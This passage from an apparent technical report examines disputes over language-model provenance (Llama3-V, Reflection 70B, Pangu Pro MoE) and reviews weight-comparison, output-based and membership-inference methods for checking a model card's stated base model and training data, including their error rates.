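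Some images may be hard for any model, which would explain part of this overlap. Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence of a shared origin. If all the figures come from the same 1,000 images, both models were right on 752, so about 118 of their 870 identical answers were identical mistakes. There are many ways to misread a character, so two separately trained models would rarely match on this many mistakes. The figures come from a republished summary, but they agree with what Liu and ModelBest said publicly.

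Other people compared the weights directly. TomoshibiAkira (2024), in *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*, published a short program that subtracts one model's weights from the other's, block by block. A comment in the code says the blocks have the same names in both models. The program's first test of this always passes because it compares two empty lists, but a later test compares the names in pairs and would stop the program at the first mismatch. The names may have matched only because someone had already converted them. Java Tech Enthusiast reports that MiniCPM's weights loaded under Llama3-V's code after the variable names were changed.

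The program was posted without its results. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences looked like random noise with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Java Tech Enthusiast adds that MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with a little random noise added to its weights, behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. Training does not normally change a model in this way. If both reports are right, somebody probably took the MiniCPM weights and added noise to make them look different.

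Peng reports in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* that the team admitted on June 2 that its architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. The next day, Garg and Sharma apologized and said they had taken the model down. They said Aljadery had written the code and they had promoted the project without knowing about the earlier model. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, they had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality but received no answer.

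Llama3-V was therefore very likely a copy of MiniCPM. The copying would have been much less objectionable if the team had credited MiniCPM, whose developers had released it openly for others to build on. The reference to Llama 3 was accurate, but it omitted the source of nearly everything new. If someone did add noise to the weights, that person knew where they came from and was hiding it. Garg and Sharma may only have been careless, as they said.

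Removing the model stopped new downloads but also made the case harder to check. The Hugging Face page returned an error, and the thread with the original accusations disappeared from GitHub. To repeat the comparison, people needed a copy of the weights downloaded during the few days they were public.

### Reflection 70B

The dispute over Reflection 70B began with its test scores and spread to what the uploaded files contained. Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company OthersideAI, released the model on September 5, 2024, calling it "the world's top open-source model". VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) reports that it was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Shumer credited its performance to "reflection tuning", which trains a model to check its reasoning for mistakes and correct them before answering. The training data was synthetic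 text from Glaive AI, a start-up founded by Sahil Chaudhary.

Part of the original model card's text seems to survive in leafspark's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-GGUF*, the card for a quantized copy. This text says the developers trained the model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and checked all the tests for overlap with the training data. It also promises the dataset and a short report for the following week. leafspark added a warning below the copied chart that the scores were "likely false".

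Shumer's reported score of 99.2% on GSM8K looked suspicious from the start. The test has 1,319 school arithmetic problems, so that score allows only about 11 misses. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* points out that some answers in the answer key are wrong. If more than 11 are wrong, a model could score 99.2% only by giving some of the same wrong answers, which would suggest it had seen the key. A fault in the scoring program could also produce such a score.

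Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, could not reproduce the results. It found the public model about as good as Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the stated base model, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. DailyAI reports that users who examined the upload concluded it was the older Llama 3 with LoRA tuning, which would mean the card gave the wrong base model.

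LoRA is a common way to train an adapter. A developer can permanently add the finished adapter to the base model's weights, but the change it makes is still recognizable. A typical square block of weights in a model of this size has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. Full fine-tuning can change each number separately, while a LoRA adapter of rank 256 builds the whole change from two narrow blocks with 4.2 million numbers between them (2 × 8,192 × 256). Anyone with the right base model can subtract its weights from the upload's and check whether the difference has this restricted form.

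Shumer said that something had gone wrong during the upload to Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), he said that the public weights were a mixture of several models and that the version running internally did better. Selected testers then got access to a private service. Artificial Analysis measured better results there, but they still fell short of those Shumer had announced, and it could not tell which model it was testing. New weights that appeared on Hugging Face performed significantly worse than the private service.

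Users also found signs that the service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suspicion was more serious than a faulty upload because, if it was correct, good results from the service would have come from another company's model.

Shumer had uploaded one set of replacement weights as ref_70_e3 and another as Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-ep2-working, names that suggest three and two epochs of training respectively. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called Enigrand compared the SHA-256 hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, of the last of the 15 weights files in each set. The hashes matched, which means the two files were almost certainly identical. leafspark concluded that the whole "epoch 3" model was identical to the "epoch 2" one, and described both as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with LoRA tuning of rank 256.

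At least one of the two names must therefore have been wrong, an error someone could easily make by uploading the wrong folder in a hurry. leafspark's finding supports the stated base model for these later uploads, but it may not fit the developers' account of the training. Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, an automatic summary of Shumer's post-mortem, says LoRA had given mediocre results at this size and the developers had switched to full fine-tuning. If the summary and leafspark are both right, the public weights did not come from the training run the developers had chosen.

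On September 10 Shumer apologized for getting ahead of himself but did not explain the discrepancies. Chaudhary admitted that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far", according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024). Shumer had also praised Glaive at the launch without mentioning that he had invested in it, though he said he had disclosed the investment earlier. The omission gave readers a reason to treat the praise with caution, but it does not make the technical claims false.

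Chaudhary published a post-mortem in early October, together with a set of weights, the training data, the training scripts and the evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores:

| Test | Announced | Post-mortem | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
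| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and so inflated the scores on tests such as MATH and GSM8K. This plausibly explains the suspicious 99.2%. Chaudhary also said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company had tried to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. They disagreed partly about how close a new score must be to the original to count as reproducing it. The drop on HumanEval is only about three of its 164 problems, but the drop on MATH is too large to dismiss.

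Chaudhary measured all the new scores himself. Summiz reports that Shumer retrained the model with Chaudhary's data and scripts and got much lower scores than the original ones. According to The Decoder, Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

The post-mortem let other people repeat the training and the tests, which they could not do in September, but it could not show which model had been running behind the private service. Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude and said it ran on Glaive's own computers, to which Shumer had no access. He acknowledged that some of the strange answers mentioning Claude could be reproduced. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that gave such answers, so the released weights could not prove that the service had used the same model in September. Server records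 from the time would have been better evidence.

When leafspark asked another volunteer to quantize the new weights, the volunteer refused, partly because they found the explanation unconvincing and partly because an earlier model had the same name. The new card did little to help users tell the two models apart, since the README in Glaive AI's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* is 178 bytes long, about one long sentence.

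The announced scores were wrong, and given the bug, error is a reasonable explanation for at least two of them. Chaudhary admitted that they had launched the model without testing whether others could download and run it. Haste alone is less able to explain the repeated mismatches between the uploads and the private service, and the post-mortem never cleared up the suspicion about Claude. These problems justify distrust, but they do not prove that Shumer or Chaudhary meant to deceive anyone.

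### Pangu Pro MoE

In the third case, neither side has conceded. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network work on each piece of text. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim was important to the company, which wanted to show that developers could build competitive models without Nvidia's hardware.

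Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei "upcycled" that model. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying some of its layers several times and then training the copies further. The method is legitimate, but a model made this way was not trained from scratch.

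Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of the network that relate words to each other. They compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last in different models. The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types of matrix, averaging 0.927. Across twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

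The group also tried the method on models with known origins. The pattern hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to make Nemotron. It also remained strongly similar in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model of its own. This last test is the most relevant because it shows that the pattern can survive the kind of conversion Huawei allegedly made. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B also resembled each other in their feed-forward layers, another main part of the network.

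The 0.927 correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison with unrelated models suggests. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, so a shared developer and similar designs can be enough to produce a score almost as high. Twelve models are also a small sample for judging how often a high score arises by chance. Pangu Pro MoE has a different tokenizer from the Qwen models, which counts slightly in Huawei's favor. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had replaced the entries for tokens that did not match, but did not show this.

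Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). This shows that Huawei had used some of Alibaba's code, but it is weak evidence of where the weights came from, for the same reason that shared code was not enough in the case of Llama3-V.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on July 5 that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its architecture contained important innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports the lab's response on the copyright notice, which was that some of the code followed common open-source practice and that the lab had properly licensed and marked all such components. That is a reasonable answer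 about the code, but in the parts of the statement that Reuters and The Decoder reported, Huawei offered no other explanation for the similar weights.

Readers had little idea who HonestAGI was or whether it had an interest in the outcome of its accusation. The paper lists six names and an Outlook address, while zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although the Wayback Machine kept a copy. The accuser's identity matters less here than it would for testimony, because the numbers come from published weights and other people could in principle recalculate them.

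Bin Adil and Aamir write that the two sides argued in the international press while no neutral party could rerun the numbers. A rerun would have shown whether the 0.927 correlation was correct, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what it meant. The correlation is a good reason to suspect that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen2.5-14B. If it did, "trained from scratch" was false, and it would be hard to believe this was an innocent mistake, since Huawei's developers would have known which weights they loaded. Otherwise, HonestAGI publicly accused them of a fraud they had not committed.

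Huawei could largely settle the matter by releasing weights saved early in training. The earliest weights should bear little resemblance to Qwen2.5-14B if the developers started from random values. If they upcycled it instead, the resemblance should be strongest at the beginning and fade during training.

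## Tests of a stated base model from the weights

The people who investigated Llama3-V, Reflection 70B and Pangu Pro MoE each had to work out their own way to compare weights. Research groups have also built general tests that anyone can run on a public model, without the developer's help, to check the base_model field of its card or a claim that it was trained from scratch.

The tests work because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a huge amount of data. Fine-tuning uses far less data and usually takes smaller steps, because large steps would destroy what the model has already learned.

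Fine-tuning also mostly keeps the neurons in the parent model's order, as Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, so an auditor can compare the two models weight by weight. The order of neurons within a layer doesn't affect a model's output, so two models trained from different random starting values end up with their neurons in unrelated orders, even if they learn similar things.

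### Four signals of shared origin

**Cosine similarity** measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If fine-tuning adds a change one-tenth as large as the base model's weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the old and new weights is 1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. Two unrelated lists of 500,000 random numbers would typically score within 0.003 of zero.

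This signal survives ordinary fine-tuning, most merging and quantization, but heavy further training weakens it. *REEF* (2024) reports that the signal became ineffective for a model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens. *REEF* instead compares activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text. That method still worked after 700 billion tokens of further training, but the auditor has to run both models.

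**Per-layer spread** measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. Yoon and colleagues used it in the Pangu dispute. A 32-layer model has a curve of 32 values for each type of attention matrix. Before comparing two models, they rescale the curves to remove differences in overall size, and if one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curve to fit. The signal survives long continued training and the reordering of neurons, but a few dozen values per curve carry little information, and unrelated models can have fairly similar curves.

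*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on more than 110 pairs of models. Per-layer spread gave high scores to models with a shared base, but it often failed to distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This matters less to an auditor checking a base_model field, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change a model's size.

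**Normalization vectors** are short lists of numbers that rescale the values passing between parts of a network. A 32-layer model with two 4,096-number vectors in each layer has only about 262,000 such numbers among its billions of weights, so a program can read them all. The vectors remain recognizable after heavy training, but Yoon and colleagues chose not to use them because a developer can easily alter them.

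**Singular values** measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, draw on earlier research which found that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values. The large values should therefore keep the pattern set in pretraining. Wang and colleagues multiply pairs of attention matrices together before calculating the values, so that reordering neurons makes no difference. They compared Llama-2-7b with several other models:

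| Compared with Llama-2-7b | Weight cosine | Singular-value score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 (ordinary fine-tune) | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma_7b (very long further training) | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Copy with 70% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.783 | 0.965 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B (cut down to a smaller model) | 0.000 | 0.905 |
| Camelidae-8x7B (expanded into a mixture of experts) | 0.020 | 0.976 |
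| Same model with its weights reordered | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (unrelated) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT-6.7b (unrelated) | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Singular values survive more kinds of change than cosine similarities do, but they can also make unrelated models look related. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Wang and colleagues' method for comparison in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, and three models that were not made from Llama-2-7b scored between 0.89 and 0.94 against it. One was OpenLLaMA, which has the same design but was trained independently. The three models' cosine similarities to Llama-2-7b were at most 0.06. A high cosine similarity is therefore much stronger evidence of derivation than a high singular-value score, but a low one is weak evidence against derivation.

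A similarity score also needs a threshold, and researchers can choose one that suits their test set. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) avoid this in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* by calculating a p-value. Their method aligns two models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token, and estimates how likely it is that a match this close would occur by chance.

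On a benchmark called LeaFBench, with each threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the newer method found every related pair, compared with 99.2% for per-layer spread and 63.4% for *REEF*. That is surprisingly poor for a method that still works after so much training, and it suggests that unrelated models can also have similar activations.

### How modelDNA combines the signals

modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, combines all four signals in a tool that runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB, but modelDNA downloads only 100 to 300 MB of it, which takes about two minutes. It first reads the index at the start of each weights file, then requests only the parts it needs.

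The tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large matrix, 524,288 in total. It picks the positions with a pseudo-random calculation based only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. The cosine between the samples is therefore a good estimate of the cosine between the full matrices. In one check, the tool read 149 MB of a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

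The tool averages each signal over the model, giving four scores s₁ to s₄, and combines them by logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

Here p is the estimated probability that one model derives from the other, and b and the w's are constants fitted to examples. None of the w's may be negative, so a higher similarity cannot lower p. If the tool cannot calculate a signal, for instance because the matrices differ in shape, it uses the average score of unrelated pairs instead.

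modelDNA reports a match only if p is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains, with a verdict that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. It also declares a tie if two base models from the same family score almost equally. Bin Adil and Aamir made it this cautious because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative. For the same reason, the tool reports a contradiction only if a card makes an explicit claim about the model's origin, and never because the base_model field is empty.

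The tool was tested on 15 models from Hugging Face, each compared with eight possible base models. It was expected to find the parent for 13 of the 15, and it ranked the right one first every time. It reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.660.

The other two models were known hard cases. One was a quantized copy in a format the tool cannot fully read, and the tool returned no verdict. The second was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" and reported the different layer counts. A "no match" verdict therefore does not show that a developer trained a model from scratch.

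Some details were wrong or missing even in the 13 successes. The tool classed Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed it so little. For the merged model AlphaMonarch-7B, it found the right family but did not detect the merge. The probabilities are less reliable than the rankings because Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula to artificial examples.

### What no errors in 107 comparisons means

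A tool that makes occasional mistakes can easily get through 107 comparisons without one. If its true false-positive rate is r and the comparisons are independent, the probability of no errors is (1 − r)¹⁰⁷. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/107) ≈ 0.028.

At 95% confidence, the test's true error rate could be as high as about 2.8%. By the same calculation, finding 13 of 13 parents is compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%.

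Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026. Comparing each of them with one unrelated base model would produce about 81,000 false matches at an error rate of 2.8%.

False matches could also outnumber real ones. Suppose 10,000 developers say they trained their models from scratch, and 100 of them are wrong. An auditor compares each model with one suspected base. At an error rate of 2.8%, the tool would falsely match about 277 of the 9,900 models that were trained from scratch. Even if it also detected all 100 false claims, 277 of its 377 matches, or nearly three-quarters, would be false.

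The 2.8% is an upper limit, and the wide gap between 0.660 and the 0.90 threshold suggests that the true rate of false matches is lower. But the 107 comparisons reuse the same 21 or so models and so are not independent, which means the limit itself is too low. Bin Adil and Aamir say their result should be read as "no errors at this scale". To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. Even at that rate, a scan of the whole hub could produce 290 false matches.

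A modelDNA match is a good reason to look more closely at a model, for example by downloading both sets of weights in full, but it is not enough evidence to accuse the developer publicly.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model has several parents, and its card may give the proportion of each. modelDNA can check these proportions because most merging methods calculate each new weight as a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it. The samples from the merged model are then the same weighted average of the parents' samples.

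Suppose that two parents have these weights at three sampled positions, and that a developer merged them in the proportions 70% A and 30% B, with small rounding errors:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Parent B | 1.10 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Merged model | 1.02 | 1.94 | 3.07 |

An auditor who does not know the proportions can call B's share β. The shares must add up to one, so A's share is 1 − β, and the merged model should equal A + β(B − A). Subtracting A leaves two short lists:

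- B − A = (0.10, −0.20, 0.20)
- merged model − A = (0.02, −0.06, 0.07)

Least squares finds the β that makes β times the first list as close as possible to the second. The formula is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares of the first list:

β = (0.002 + 0.012 + 0.014) / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.028 / 0.09 ≈ 0.31.

The auditor recovers 69% A and 31% B, close to the true recipe.

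Requiring the shares to sum to one is essential with real models. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so their weights are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Without the constraint, very different sets of shares can fit almost equally well, and small errors determine which set fits best. The constraint limits the calculation to the differences between the parents, which mostly come from separate fine-tuning runs and point in different directions.

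Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on merged models with published recipes. The developer of Monarch-7B had combined three models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose proportions change from layer to layer, the recovered shares for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

An auditor must give the tool a list of possible parents, and a wrong list produces a misleading answer. The tool gave Monarch-7B, the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, a share of 1.000 when the list included it. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than how AlphaMonarch-7B was made.

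modelDNA reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the mismatch left by the best single parent, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance when a sibling model is among the candidates. The merged model Monarch-7B reached only 21.9%, partly because its merging method randomly drops some changes from each parent. The tool therefore labelled the result ambiguous, even though it estimated each parent's share correctly.

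### Reconstructing whole family trees

Testing against one suspected base model helps little when nobody knows which model to suspect. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduces MoTHer, a method that takes a set of models and works out which models descend from which others.

MoTHer starts from the distance between two models' weights, which grows with the number of links between them. Suppose the imaginary Heron-7B-Instruct is at a distance of 2 from Heron-7B, and fine-tuning it into Heron-Mail moves the weights a distance of 1 in an unrelated direction. Heron-Mail is then at a distance of 1 from the Instruct version and √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 from Heron-7B. An auditor could use these distances to detect a card that lists Heron-7B as the base model but omits the Instruct version.

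The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model is the parent. To infer the parent, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. The researchers found that extreme weights become more common during general pretraining and less common during specialized fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent. An algorithm then picks the set of links that best fits the distances and directions.

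The researchers tested MoTHer mainly on image models that they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew the true trees. It recovered 94% of the links among 105 fully fine-tuned models, and all the links among 105 models trained with LoRA adapters of different ranks. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy fell to 79%. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 although the cards describe them as siblings. The user has to supply the number of trees and the kind of training each model had.

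Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues later proposed a Model Atlas, a map of all public models and the links between them. They built a first version, with about 63,000 models, from the parents that uploaders had declared. Fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, so most of the map is missing, and they suggested using weights to fill it in.

They also state that over 60% of models have no documentation at all, a figure that others often repeat as the share without documented parentage. It seems to come from the MoTHer study, which counted both models with no card and models whose cards had no useful information about their pretrained base. Of more than 800,000 models, at least 36% had no card, and a language model classified about 35% of the remaining cards as uninformative, for a total of about 60%. Because that total includes models with cards, Laufer and colleagues could still find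 cards for 67% of models. Even informative cards often gave only the original base model and skipped the immediate parent. After reading 500 cards, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that only about 165,000 of the 800,000 models, or one in five, named their immediate parent.

### Testing from outputs alone

Some companies offer a model only as an online service, so outsiders cannot see its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests such a model by giving it and a suspected parent the same random prompts and counting how often their next tokens match.

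Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers measure how often the tested model agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect is the parent only if the tested model agrees with it significantly more often than with any control. Suppose that Heron-Mail agrees with Heron-7B-Instruct on 540 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310. The difference is about 10 standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

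The test covered two collections totaling more than 600 models, each with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs.

With more prompts, the test found more true pairs but also more false ones. For example, if a model agrees with one candidate on 33% of prompts and with the next on 31%, the difference is about 1 standard error with 1,000 prompts and 3 with 10,000. With enough prompts the difference becomes statistically significant, but it may exist only because the two models had similar training data.

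The choice of controls is at least as important. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which included many specialized models. A medical model will agree more with another medical model than with general ones, so the test can indicate that two models are related when they only share a subject.

Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of error with a different output test. A Chinese-language derivative of Llama-2-7b scored only 0.03 for similarity to its parent, while the independently trained OpenLLaMA scored 0.96. The cosine similarity of the weights was 0.93 for the derivative and 0.01 for OpenLLaMA, which correctly identified the relationship in both cases. An auditor should therefore rely on the weights first when they are public.

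### Derivation that the tests miss, and doubtful answer keys

Distillation leaves no trace in the weights, because the new model has its own starting weights and learns only from the other model's outputs. A model distilled from a commercial chatbot could therefore appear independent of it in every test in this section. Tests that compare outputs may detect a resemblance, but they cannot easily show whether it comes from distillation or from similar training data.

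A determined developer can also disguise a copied model well enough to defeat tests that researchers had believed robust.

A more basic problem is that researchers often take the correct answers for their tests from developers' declarations. Zhang and colleagues assigned 128 models to eight base models and got 126 right (98.44%), but they took the true bases from public documentation. If a developer had named the wrong base, a correct result from the weights would have counted as an error. Nikolić and colleagues compiled their larger collection automatically and verified its parent–child pairs less thoroughly. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided the base_model tag and used technical reports, release notes and cards from the organizations concerned, which are better sources but still depend on what developers declare.

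The high agreement is still some evidence that the documentation is accurate, because the weights are a separate source from the card, whereas the same software may have filled in both the card and a configuration file. If many of the 128 developers had named the wrong family, the weights and the documentation could hardly have agreed on 126. But the agreement covers only models with a documented base, and several of the eight bases are successive versions of one model. The few errors were mostly between closely related models, such as Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.2, where either the test or the documentation could be wrong.

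## Tests of stated training data from a model's behaviour

Comparing weights can show that the imaginary email model Heron-Mail descends from Heron-7B-Instruct, but the weights contain no list of the texts used to train it. An outsider usually has to check the datasets field on a model card by giving the model texts and measuring how it responds.

One positive test for an unlisted dataset can show that a model card's list of training data is incomplete, but no number of negative tests can confirm that the list is complete. Suppose a card lists only one dataset, support-mail-es. An auditor can test whether the model shows signs of training on those emails. Testing whether the developer used anything else is much harder, because the auditor has to guess what to look for. If the developer also used a private archive of chat logs, the auditor could test a thousand public datasets without detecting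 it.

The answer also depends on what the list is meant to cover. Heron-Mail learned indirectly from all of Heron-7B's training data, so a test may detect text that Heron-Mail's developer never handled.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so the simplest test compares the average probability of the text's tokens with that of similar texts that were not in the training data.

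Any model assigns a high probability to some texts, such as "Thank you for contacting us", so researchers have devised several corrections. The zlib test adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Other tests compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Researchers often report a test's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

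Many promising early results came from badly matched texts. A popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as training texts and pages from after 2023 as unseen texts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested Min-K% on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public dataset. The AUC was about 0.7 on WikiMIA but fell to about 0.5 when both groups of Wikipedia articles came from the Pile's own random split. The researchers then compared the Pile's held-out articles with the post-2023 pages. Pythia had trained on neither group, yet the AUC was again 0.7, because the test was detecting the age of the articles.

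Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained simple classifiers on the texts' words and dates, without using the model at all. These classifiers beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined. On WikiMIA, their classifier identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, compared with 43.2% identified by the best method that used a model. Even a one-month gap between texts was detectable, since scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for one conference's submissions.

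The tests lose most of their apparent success when the split is clean. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.505 and 0.504 for two standard tests on the language model OLMo 7B, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that anyone who uses a test to show that a model was trained on a text must know how often the test flags texts that the developer did not use. This can be measured only on texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not. Outsiders rarely have such texts, and improving the test would not provide them.

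### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether much more computing power would make membership inference attacks more accurate. They trained over 4,000 reference models, more than an ordinary auditor could train. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 for models trained in a typical way, with one pass through the data. In one experiment, half of the candidate texts were training texts. Of the 1,000 texts with the strongest scores, 713 were training texts.

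*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, matching the texts for quality, date and wording where possible. The simple zlib test from 2021 reached an AUC of 0.68, and no other test, including the newer ones, scored higher. Results varied greatly with the kind of text. The more effective tests averaged 0.88 on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K but 0.50 on one collection of academic papers.

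Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement of error rates, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to choose one from each. They then repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted. The original model served as a nearly ideal reference because it had seen the same data apart from the replaced passages.

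For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined version caught 8.8%, and tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%. Suppose an auditor used the main test to screen 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. It would correctly flag about 8 and falsely flag about 998, so more than 99% of the documents it flagged would not be in the training data.

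Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the main test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Repetition also made detection easier. The test detected 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

These results suggest that the fine-tuning datasets named on many cards may be easier to detect than pretraining data, since developers often train on a small dataset several times. Auditors can also use the public base model as a reference. But fine-tuning on Spanish customer emails probably raises the probability a model assigns to all such emails, including those the developer never used. Banaei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on scientific papers also made the papers they had left out more probable, and that this gain was nearly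 twice the extra gain from including a paper. An auditor who compared Heron-Mail only with its base model could easily mistake the effect of training on similar emails for evidence of training on a particular one.

### Pooling many texts

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts to test whether a developer used a whole collection. Suppose an auditor pairs each email in support-mail-es with a similar one that its owner never published. If the developer did not use the dataset, Heron-Mail should predict the published email better in about half the pairs. A rate of 60% over many pairs would be evidence that the developer did use it.

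| Pairs | Expected by chance | Observed | Probability of a result this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | about 3% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | about 0.004% |

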